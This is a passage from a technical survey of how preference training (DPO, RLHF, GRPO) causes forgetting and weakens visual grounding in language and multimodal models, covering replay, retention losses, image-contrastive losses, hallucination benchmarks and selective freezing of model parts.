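| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.93 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 3.33 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 8.06 | 0.70 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

Most of the protection came from training on less data. The full helpfulness set required about 1,000 updates, and the 5 percent subsets required about 50. Random selection achieved 58 to 97 percent of the reduction in forgetting. The clearer benefit of scoring the pairs was that the model learned more from the same number of them, particularly in the harmlessness runs.

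The remaining differences in forgetting are small, and the paper gives only one result per setting. In the first row, most of the 1.2-point advantage over random selection comes from a 164-problem coding test on which the two methods differ by nine problems. The measure of gain is also narrow, because it compares the probabilities the model assigns to existing texts and doesn't evaluate what the model writes. A developer who tries this should also train on a random subset of the same size, since a shorter run on random data might do nearly as well.

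### Replaying old data

Replay is an older technique, and InstructGPT was an early use of it in preference training. The first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues responded by adding the pretraining objective to the preference objective $J$:

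$$J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the new term. Adding this term reduced the performance drops on all four tests and worked better than raising β. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on the other three tests.

The gradient calculation from the first section shows what replay adds. If training follows $g_{\mathrm{new}} + \gamma\, g_{\mathrm{old}}$, the old loss changes by about

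$$-\eta\,\big(\langle g_{\mathrm{old}}, g_{\mathrm{new}}\rangle + \gamma\,\|g_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2\big)$$

With $g_{\mathrm{new}} = (3, 4)$ and $g_{\mathrm{old}} = (-1, 0)$, the first term is −3, so preference training alone increases the old loss. A γ of 3 cancels the increase. At a minimum of the old loss, $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ is zero, so replay has almost no effect until the old loss has risen.

Replay's main drawbacks are that it adds computation and requires the original training data. Every replayed token takes about as much computation as a token of supervised training, so a batch with equal amounts of old and new text takes much more computation than the new text alone. Few developers have the original data, because companies that release a model's weights rarely release everything it was trained on. Even for developers who have the data, replaying 15 million tokens from a 15-trillion-token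 corpus covers only a millionth of it, and the sample may contain no examples of a rare skill.

Developers can substitute public text, or collect prompts for the abilities they want to keep and let the starting model answer them. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats replay as a way to limit KL on old prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that if an old task's reward has a range of $B$ and responses have $H$ tokens, a forward KL of $D$ nats per token can reduce the average reward on that task by at most $B\sqrt{HD/2}$. This bound is loose. For 200-token responses, a KL of only 0.001 nats per token allows a loss of 32% of the reward range.

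The amount of replay also matters. In the OGPSA experiments on Llama, mixing 10,000 general examples into DPO preserved general abilities but left almost no safety gain. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, replayed general data during verifiable-reward RL and found that some rewards levelled off up to three times as fast as others. Their method therefore adjusts each objective's weight during training, favouring objectives that are still improving or fluctuating. At its default setting, an objective whose loss has just fallen by 20 percent gets only about 5 percent more weight than an equally steady one that has levelled off, so much of the benefit may come from replay itself. The formula also gives less weight to an objective whose loss is rising steadily, even though a rising loss is a sign of forgetting.

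### Retention terms on the chosen response

A cheaper descendant of the pretraining mix needs no old data. It adds the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{|y_w|} \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Yuan used this retention term and traced it to Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Razin and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for likelihood displacement.

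This term protects the chosen texts, which are part of the new data. It contains no information about other tasks, so it is not a form of replay. In Yuan's study, routing accuracy still fell by 30 points with the term, but there was no run without it for comparison.

If another model wrote the chosen responses, the term amounts to supervised fine-tuning on that model's text, which caused a lot of forgetting in the experiments with Llama and Qwen. Adding the term could therefore increase drift. This too is an inference, but it's a good reason to start with a small λ and include a run without the term.

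### What to try first

Developers who have already tried a lower learning rate can reasonably start with the data change that takes the least work, and stop making changes once the model's old abilities stay within the limits they set before training. The likelihood term is worth adding only if the logs show the chosen responses becoming less likely.

| Order | Change to the data | Sign that it has failed |
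|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train on fewer pairs, chosen by reference margin and length | At the same gain, old scores are no better than with a random subset of the same size |
| 2 | Let the current model write the pairs, and refresh them before each pass | The best and worst samples get nearly the same reward and the gain stalls, or old scores fall as fast as before |
| 3 | Add a likelihood term on the chosen response | The chosen response stays as likely as before but old scores keep falling |
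| 4 | Replay prompts or text for the abilities that are still declining | The replayed abilities hold while others fall, or the preference gain disappears |

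## Keeping a multimodal model's answers tied to the image

Preference training can weaken a multimodal model's visual grounding, the degree to which its answers depend on what is in the image. This can happen even as the answers become more detailed and earn more reward, and text-only tests would not reveal it.

### How a picture reaches the language model

Most open multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connector, often a single matrix, converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the question's tokens. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, LLaVA-RLHF. A single linear layer connects its image encoder, CLIP, to Vicuna, a language model with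 7 or 13 billion parameters. The larger version splits each 336-by-336-pixel image into 14-by-14-pixel patches, which gives 576 vectors.

The language model in a multimodal system has learned from far more text than images, so it can often produce a plausible answer from the question alone. LLaVA, on which LLaVA-RLHF builds, learned to discuss images from only about 150,000 synthetic conversations. When Sun and colleagues asked LLaVA the colour of a fire hydrant's cap, it answered red, a sensible guess for a hydrant, but the cap in the picture was yellow.

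### Why the loss can fall without the image

The DPO loss falls when the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one rise relative to the reference model. Both responses in a pair share the same image, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model would answer with a different image.

Suppose the training data contain a picture of a yellow cap, with "yellow" as the chosen answer and "red" as the rejected one. The table shows how often a model answers "yellow" to this picture and to a picture of a red cap that is not in the data. The rest of the time it answers "red".

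| Model | "Yellow" for the yellow cap (%) | "Yellow" for the red cap (%) | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0.69 |
| After a change in wording only | 90 | 80 | 0.15 |
| After better use of the image | 90 | 10 | 0.15 |

The two trained models have the same loss, but one has just become more likely to output "yellow" for any hydrant, whatever its color. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness if the reward model is inaccurate on images, because the policy can then earn reward through the length or tone of its answers.

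Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested how much DPO gains from the images in its preference data. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. Both versions scored about the same on a test of answers about pictures, so DPO could apparently teach the model as much for this test from text alone. Both runs used rank-64 LoRA, so limiting the training to a low-rank adapter was not enough to make DPO use the images.

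The experiment doesn't show that the finished model ignores images, since both versions received them during the test. The gain from DPO was also small, from 2.11 to 2.28 on a six-point scale over 96 questions. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 2 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.2.

### Swapping or blanking the image

A more direct check is to give the finished model the same question and answer with a different image $\tilde m$, or a blank one, and measure how much the answer's log-probability changes:

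$$G = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid m, x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde m, x)$$

For the answer "yellow", swapping the yellow cap for the red one gives a $G$ of 0.41 nats before training. It falls to 0.12 after the change in wording and rises to 2.20 after better use of the image. The check needs only two model passes per question and no judge.

A value of $G$ means little by itself, so it should be compared with the reference model's value on the same questions. The answers to these questions should vary from picture to picture, since a model can say what colour grass usually is without seeing an image. In longer answers, it is better to score only the words that depend on the picture, because the others dilute the difference. A blank image is the easiest replacement, but it is unlike anything in ordinary training data, and that alone could lower the answer's probability. A similar scene with a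 different correct answer is a fairer test.

A large $G$ shows that the answer depends on the image, but the answer can still be wrong. A model that consistently misreads pictures would also have a large $G$, so developers need to test accuracy too.

### What hallucination tests count

A hallucination, in this context, is a claim that the image does not support. Studies of preference training use several common tests.

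| Test | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Say yes or no to whether an object is present | Accuracy, F1 (which combines precision and recall), share of yes answers |
| Object HalBench | Describe 300 images | Share of responses, and of object mentions, that include an absent object |
| MMHal-Bench | Answer 96 open questions, some with false premises | Quality from 0 to 6, share of answers with a hallucination |
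| AMBER | Describe about 1,000 images; a separate part has yes-or-no questions | Absent objects named, and coverage, the share of present objects named |
| HallusionBench | Answer 1,129 questions on 346 images, including visual illusions | Accuracy |

MMHal-Bench scores can mislead. In the benchmark's original form, the GPT-4 judge does not receive the image and relies instead on a list of objects and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues, who created the benchmark, warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

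Most of these scores reward precision, the share of named objects that are in the picture. Recall is the share of objects in the picture that the description names. If a picture contains ten objects and a caption names eight, of which six are present, the caption's precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent. A shorter caption that names four objects, all present, has perfect precision but a recall of only 40 percent. On a test that counts only the absent objects a caption names, the shorter caption scores better, although it describes less of the picture.

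In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) showed the trade-off without changing the captioning model's weights. LLaVA-1.5 generated 30 candidates for each sentence of a caption, and their program kept the one with the best weighted mix of two scores, one for avoiding absent objects and one for naming present ones.

| Weight on avoiding absent objects | Mentions of absent objects (%) | Recall (%) |
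|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions, no selection | 15.1 | 81.3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 76.0 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 81.6 |
| 0 | 24.2 | 85.2 |

With a weight of 0.25, hallucinations halved and recall did not fall, so reducing hallucinations doesn't always lower recall. But if a report gives only the hallucination rate, readers can't tell whether recall fell.

### From language drift to LLaVA-RLHF

Researchers proposed using images to limit drift before preference-trained chatbots existed. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one model to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German. The first model's reward was the log-probability of the correct German sentence. The German translations' BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 16.3 to 24.5, but the score for the intermediate English fell from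 27.2 to 12.4. In one pair, the first model began to use "punk" to mean "child", and the second could still translate it into German well enough.

They then rewarded English to which a separate language model gave a high probability, which raised the English score to 21.6. This reward encourages fluent sentences but does not measure whether their meaning is correct. Adding a reward for matching a photograph of the scene raised the score to 23.7. The photograph reward helped little without the fluency reward, giving a score of only 14.2. Scores varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so no single comparison is conclusive, but the photograph reward helped with all four language models that Lee and colleagues tried. The experiment used policy gradients but no human preferences.

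LLaVA-RLHF brought human preferences to image-reading models in 2023. Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, in which workers chose the response with fewer hallucinations, using helpfulness only to break ties. They then trained the model with PPO, using rank-64 LoRA on the attention and feed-forward layers. They said they used LoRA to fit the policy, reference model, reward model and value model on one GPU. They did not present it as a way to limit drift, and because every RLHF run used it, one cannot tell from their results whether full fine-tuning would have caused more drift.

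The KL coefficient was set to 0.1 to guard against over-optimisation. The penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the reference model when both are given the image, so it helps preserve how the reference model uses images. But like any penalty that sums divergence over tokens, it gives no extra weight to the few words that depend on the image.

Their early reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, so they gave it five human-written captions of the picture or, for some questions, three written explanations of the answer. The reward model had this information both when training on the comparisons and when scoring responses, but the policy was never given it. They also penalised length and rewarded correct answers to questions with a known answer. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter policy, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in both RLHF runs.

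| Training | Chat quality, relative to GPT-4 (%) | MMHal-Bench score | POPE F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF with factual information | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF improved chat quality by 7 points without improving the MMHal-Bench score, as one would expect if much of the reward came from wording. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer responses. Factual information raised the score, but the share of answers with a hallucination went from 67 to 68 percent in the smaller model and from 55 to 57 percent in the larger one. The better scores must therefore reflect more informative answers rather than fewer answers with false claims.

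On drift, they compare slight declines on broad benchmarks in the smaller model to the alignment tax, and expect larger models to avoid them.

### Pairs that differ only in the image

Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy for DPO that makes the image the only thing that varies. Their method, mDPO, keeps the chosen response $y_w$ and pairs the original image $m_w$ with a less suitable one, $m_l$:

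$$L_{\mathrm{image}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, x)} \right)$$

In the hydrant example, let $m_l$ be the picture of the red cap. The change in wording multiplies the probability of "yellow" by 1.5 for the yellow cap and by 2 for the red one, so at β = 1 the image loss rises from 0.69 to 0.85. Better use of the image lowers it to 0.15, so the image loss distinguishes two models to which ordinary DPO gives the same loss.

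mDPO adds this loss to the ordinary DPO loss, together with an anchor that discourages training from making the chosen response less likely than under the reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, x)} \right)$$

The image $m_l$ was a random crop covering less than 20 percent of the original picture. Using an unrelated picture instead worked much less well, probably because the mismatch was too easy to detect.

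*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same image loss but makes $m_l$ by adding heavy noise to the original image. It also adds text losses that give extra weight to the segments where the chosen and rejected responses differ, and that control divergence token by token. The table combines results from the two papers. Hallucination is the share of Object HalBench responses that name an absent object, and coverage comes from AMBER.

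| Model and method | Hallucination (%): before | DPO | New method | Coverage (%): before | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 43.0 | 44.3 | 27.0 | 75.6 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, mDPO | 54.7 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 55.1 | 52.4 |
| Muffin 13B, CHiP | 21.5 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 48.3 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, CHiP | 14.1 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 57.8 |

CHiP's headline result is a reduction in hallucination relative to DPO of 52.7 percent for Muffin and 55.5 percent for LLaVA-1.6, or 6.9 and 6.1 percentage points. The test has only 300 images, so LLaVA-1.6's 4.9 percent hallucination rate with CHiP amounts to about 15 responses. Treating the two sets of responses as independent samples gives a 95 percent interval of about 20 percent to over 70 percent for either relative reduction. CHiP very likely helped on this test, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.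 On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell much less, from 52.1 to 49.0 percent for Muffin and from 43.8 to 39.6 percent for LLaVA-1.6.

The image loss accounts for only part of the reduction in hallucination. With LLaVA-1.6, adding the image loss alone to DPO lowered hallucination from 11.0 to 9.8 percent. Adding only the extra text losses lowered it to 9.2 percent, and adding both lowered it to 4.9 percent.

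Coverage was lower under the new method than under DPO in all four comparisons. Bunny also lost 8 points compared with its starting model. Wang and colleagues consider this decrease minor given the drop in hallucinations, but it may matter to a user who relies on descriptions to find out what is in a room.

Another choice is whether to train the image encoder. Fu and colleagues froze it in their main runs and trained the connector and the language model. Unfreezing it made little difference under DPO, but under CHiP it lowered coverage by another 3 points and raised hallucination on MMHal-Bench from 39.6 to 43.8 percent. Freezing the encoder seems a sensible default for losses of this kind, though the evidence comes from one model.

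### Criticisms of the image losses

Later work makes two main criticisms, one of which is mathematical. In ordinary DPO the term β ln $Z$ cancels out, but $Z$ depends on the whole input, including the image, so the terms for two different images generally differ. For example, if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model is right 60 percent of the time on one image and 90 percent on the other, the terms at β = 1 are 0.71 and 0.93. The image loss ignores this difference.

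Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, avoid the mismatch with a method called SymMPO. They find a similar image $m'$ with its own correct answer $y'$, and make each answer the rejected one for the other image. Writing $h(m,y)$ for β times the log-ratio of answer $y$ given image $m$, the central part of their loss is

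$$L_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\ln\sigma\big(h(m,y) - h(m,y')\big) - \ln\sigma\big(h(m',y') - h(m',y)\big)$$

Each difference now involves only one image, so $Z$ cancels. In the hydrant example, favouring "yellow" everywhere raises this loss from 1.39 to 2.10, because it helps on one picture but hurts more on the other. Using the image better lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.31.

Their results don't consistently favour image losses, however. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with three methods on the same images and prompts.

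| Method | Object HalBench: hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench: hallucination (%) | AMBER yes-or-no accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9 | 49.0 | 71.3 |
| mDPO | 19.9 | 50.0 | 80.6 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 42.7 | 82.6 |

Plain DPO did best on Object HalBench, and the 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that the captions behind their preference data lacked fine detail. That could explain weak descriptions in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why DPO did better with the same captions. Perhaps the DPO model named fewer objects; a coverage score would show whether it did.

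Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the other criticism in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. They argue that a model can reject a crude replacement image for its style or background without checking the detail in question. They used an image editor to change one detail at a time, such as an object's colour, and produced 19,453 altered pictures. Their method, IC-VCO, shows the model both pictures in one prompt and tells it which to answer about, so the whole input is the same for both responses. It also trains on single images, since users normally supply only one.

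The table gives average scores over five benchmarks of hallucination and visual perception, using the edited pictures for training.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| SymMPO variant | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| IC-VCO | 63.4 | 66.8 |

IC-VCO came first in both cases, but on LLaVA-OneVision it beat plain DPO by only 0.7 points. Using edited pictures instead of synthetic ones for DPO had raised the same model's score by 1.1 points, so the choice of pictures mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. IC-VCO also lowered the two models' scores on AMBER's questions about relations between objects by 4 and 2 points from before training, whereas DPO raised both. Deng and colleagues suggest that the scores may have dropped because only 828 of the edits changed a relation.

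They also tried to measure the harm from the mathematical mismatch. Replacing pairs of responses with pairs of images lowered scores by 2.0 points with synthetic pictures and 0.6 with edited ones, but this changes both the algebra and what the model learns to compare. In a closer test, they kept both pictures in the prompt and compared the same response under different instructions about which picture to use. This reintroduced the mismatch but did less harm. The mismatch is therefore real, but it is probably not the main reason image losses give uneven results.

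### Objects that go unmentioned

Mañas and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter Meta model whose training included DPO, named 71.5 percent of the objects in a standard set of photographs, while LLaVA-1.5 named 81.3 percent. However, only 5.8 percent of Llama's object mentions were wrong, compared with 15.1 percent of LLaVA's. The researchers suggest that preference and safety training may have made Llama more conservative.

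This is a conjecture, and their comparison cannot test it. The two models differ in size, design and training data. LLaVA was also told to describe the image in detail and Llama to describe it in a few sentences, although the captions came out about equally long. On AMBER the order reverses, with Llama covering 66.0 percent of the objects and LLaVA 49.3 percent.

LLaVA-RLHF provides better evidence because the same model can be compared before and after preference training. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are in the image, so recall and precision can be calculated from the published accuracy and share of yes answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, RLHF lowered recall from about 80 to 75 percent and raised precision from about 85 to 89 percent. In the larger model, recall fell from about 76 to 73 percent. Preference training can therefore make a model miss more of the objects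 in an image, though POPE tests yes-or-no answers and not descriptions.

Llama can probably still name some of the missing objects. When Mañas and colleagues selected its sentences for recall alone, it named 74.1 percent of the objects with no change to its weights. To find out whether preference training caused the rest of the gap, researchers would need to compare Llama's captions from before and after that stage, using the same instruction and photographs.

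## Which abilities multimodal models keep or lose

Learning to read images can weaken a language model's text skills, and preference training can sometimes reverse that loss.

### A loss that DPO repaired

Supervised training on questions about images lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.57 for Vicuna, the underlying language model, to 5.99 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, repaired the loss with about 5,000 questions on graphs and photographs. For each question, they sampled four answers from LLaVA, had Google's Gemini score them, and paired the best answer with one that scored at least 2 points lower. They then trained LLaVA on these pairs using DPO and rank-128 LoRA.

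In the table, AlpacaEval is the share of text answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and MM-Bench tests visual knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | MM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 6.57 | 81.4 | – |
| LLaVA | 5.99 | 79.3 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA, supervised on answers from elsewhere | 5.01 | 50.2 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA, supervised on its own best answers | 6.22 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
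| LLaVA, DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 66.8 |

The 5,000 training questions all came with images, so they are very unlikely to have retaught the model to write essays or code. Visual training had more likely suppressed those skills than erased them. But DPO might have raised Vicuna's score too, so some of the gain may be general improvement rather than recovery of suppressed skills. Some may also be noise, since MT-Bench has only 160 answers. When Li and colleagues swapped the labels on a random half of the pairs, which removes the preference signal on average, the score still rose to 6.26.

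The two supervised runs used the same settings, so the gap between them fits the earlier evidence that training on a model's own samples causes less drift. DPO's lead over both is harder to interpret because DPO used an eighth of their learning rate.

The drop on MM-Bench is less than one standard error. Li and colleagues contrast this result with LLaVA-RLHF's score of 60.1, but that model started from an earlier version of LLaVA, so the comparison does not show how much RLHF lowered performance.

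*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) also tested text skills after preference training, using two small multimodal models. DPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and similarly on common sense and school maths. The advantage on MMLU may come from overlap between its subjects and the preference data.

### Seven tasks in a row

Most larger studies of retention use other kinds of training. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL with verifiable rewards, training all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence.

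By the end of training, accuracy on each task was an average of 10.4 points below its best score with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Little of this difference is due to GRPO learning less, since its average best score was 62.3 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows results on tests outside the training tasks, with the model told to reason before answering.

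| Test | Before (%) | Supervised (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO, no KL penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, university-level questions with images | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, text questions | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE, presence of objects | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 74.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to lower scores partly because the model benefits less from reasoning. Reasoning before answering raised the MMLU-Pro score from 40.0 to 47.5 percent before training, but made almost no difference afterwards (30.1 and 30.6 percent), perhaps because the training answers were short.

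Lai and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is not the main reason GRPO forgets less, because average accuracy on the seven tasks was almost the same without it. But training without the penalty became unstable on the last three tasks and needed several restarts. The resulting model also scored 12 points lower than the starting model on POPE when it reasoned first, although it scored higher when it answered directly. This drop is a good reason to keep the penalty when the answers involve reasoning about images.

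Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times that of reinforcement learning, which weakens the comparison. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than the source of the text did, so a supervised run at a lower learning rate might have closed some of the gap. Even at the lower rate, another reinforcement learning algorithm in the study, ReMax, reduced the MMLU-Pro score by 12 points.

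In a shorter sequence of three tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, replay (mixing in 25 percent old data) reduced forgetting under supervised training from 4.4 to 2.8 points. Forgetting under GRPO was 0.4 points.

### What reasoning training can cost

Training on reasoning can weaken perception even when most visual scores improve. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The model's score for marking the part of an image that a sentence describes fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Its score for reading text in images fell by about 1 point, while its scores on the other seven benchmarks rose, including tests of diagrams and everyday photographs.

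Replay with equal weights raised the marking score to 65.2, and their reweighted replay raised it to 67.2, so most of the improvement came from the old data. They expect the method to work with preference objectives but did not test it on them.

They also found that many public reasoning models did worse than their base models on perception tests. Some of those losses probably come from badly formatted answers. For example, Vision-R1-7B scored zero on multiple-choice questions about diagrams, where guessing would get about a quarter right.

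### Which parts of the language model to train

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of training different parts of a model. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach LLaVA-OneVision, an open 7-billion-parameter model, five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. They also tested it on eight benchmarks that the training did not cover, including ones on charts, documents and science questions. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over three different training orders.

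| Part trained | Gain just after learning each skill | Gain on all five skills at the end | Change on the eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 29.9 | 9.2 | −27.4 |
| Image encoder | 9.6 | −0.5 | −10.8 |
| Connector | 2.3 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | 31.8 | 13.0 | −23.3 |
| Attention matrices | 24.9 | 23.1 | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.1 | 15.5 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrix frozen | 30.5 | 27.1 | −2.1 |

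The last row needs some explanation. In these models, a feed-forward layer computes

$$W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x\big)$$

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices determine which features are active, and the down matrix turns those features into a change in the vector from which the model predicts its next token. Zhu and colleagues froze the down matrix to keep training from shifting the model's outputs on every task.

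Freezing the down matrix does not strictly limit the outputs. Its 18,944 columns are directions in a space of only 3,584 dimensions, so new combinations of features could still produce almost any output. The protection must come from how training behaves in practice, which makes it less certain to carry over to other data.

The result carried over only partly to other models. On Qwen2.5-VL, training only the attention matrices gave almost the same gain as training the whole language model, 16.1 against 16.8 points. Scores on the other benchmarks rose by 0.6 points with attention-only training but fell by 24.6 with the whole language model. On LLaVA-NeXT, however, scores on the other benchmarks fell by 7.7 points with attention-only training, 8.7 with training of only the gate and up matrices, and 35.9 with training of the whole language model.

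The averages in the table also depend on which skill came last. Two of the three orders ended with counting or clock reading, the two skills that did the most damage when taught alone. In the order ending with clocks, training the whole language model lowered scores by 9.5 points, far less than the 23.3-point average. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the learning rate for each part of the model, so training the whole language model at a lower rate might have preserved more of its abilities.

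LoRA did worse in this study than training the gate and up matrices directly. With the skills trained in the same order, LoRA adapters on the feed-forward layers ended with 60.8 percent on the five skills and 72.2 percent on the other benchmarks, compared with 73.4 and 76.2 percent for direct training. The learning rate listed for the main experiments, 5 × 10⁻⁶, would be low for an adapter, which could explain why LoRA learned less but not why it also forgot more.

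### Skills that came back

Much of the apparent forgetting was reversible. When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model on counting, its average score on the other benchmarks fell from 76.3 to 66.4 percent. Training on medical images then raised the average to 74.3 percent, although the medical data was largely unrelated to charts or documents.

The likely cause is that training on counting taught the model a form of answer that it began to use everywhere. When asked to describe a picture, a model with retrained feed-forward layers replied, "There are 2 photos in the photo." Zhu and colleagues tracked the probability of number words in captions for 100 images and found that it rose as benchmark scores fell, with a rank correlation of −0.84. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because both measures tend to change as training goes on. It is more convincing that number words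 became less likely again as the scores recovered.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. Adding a KL penalty towards the previous model's outputs while training the feed-forward layers raised the final benchmark average from 72.8 to 75.9 percent. Training only the first 23 of 28 layers taught the new skills about as well as training every layer and caused much less forgetting. Training only the last five layers, which had accounted for most of the shift in outputs, taught the model little.

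Preference data dominated by one style could have a similar effect. If a model does worse at describing images after preference training, developers should read some of its descriptions before concluding that its visual ability has declined.

### Training the image encoder

Training the image encoder had one of the worst trade-offs in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) studied forgetting in CLIP, the encoder that LLaVA uses. Xia trained CLIP on four supervised image-classification tasks, using either full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA, and measured retention, the share of its original accuracy that CLIP kept on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories that it had not been trained to classify.

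| New task | Full fine-tuning: accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning: retention (%) | LoRA: accuracy (%) | LoRA: retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 97.2 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| Pet breeds | 88.3 | 21.8 | 89.9 | 97.7 |
| Textures | 71.8 | 21.4 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | 94.6 | 7.0 | 80.8 | 67.2 |

CLIP originally scored 61.3 percent on CIFAR-100, and the satellite models ended at about 25 and 53 percent. The gap was smaller on food photographs, where they retained 83.6 and 99.0 percent of their original accuracy.

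This is better evidence for LoRA than most comparisons. Xia tried four learning rates for each method with three seeds, and LoRA and full fine-tuning learned pets and textures about equally well. On satellite images, full fine-tuning retained only 55 percent even at the lowest learning rate. The exception is traffic signs, where LoRA learned much less.

However, the results do not show that low rank was responsible. Apart from a final projection that both methods trained, the adapters changed only two kinds of attention matrix, while full fine-tuning changed the whole encoder. Which weights are trained matters, because training only the last block at a high learning rate retained 83.8 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a full fine-tuning run that changed the weights less. Training the same attention matrices directly, without adapters, would help separate the effect of rank from the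 effect of which weights are trained.

Developers who train the encoder can get an early warning of capability loss without labelled data. Xia used centred kernel alignment, which compares two models' internal representations of the same images. Scores from about 200 images, taken after the first of six passes through the data, ranked 48 runs by their final retention with a correlation of 0.96.

Freezing the encoder is common in reinforcement learning, and *Vision-G1* (2025) does so. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) tested freezing on two 38-billion-parameter models and found that it improved their average scores on reasoning with images. In preference training, the direct evidence comes from Fu and colleagues' CHiP experiments, in which freezing also worked better.

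### Models that also generate images

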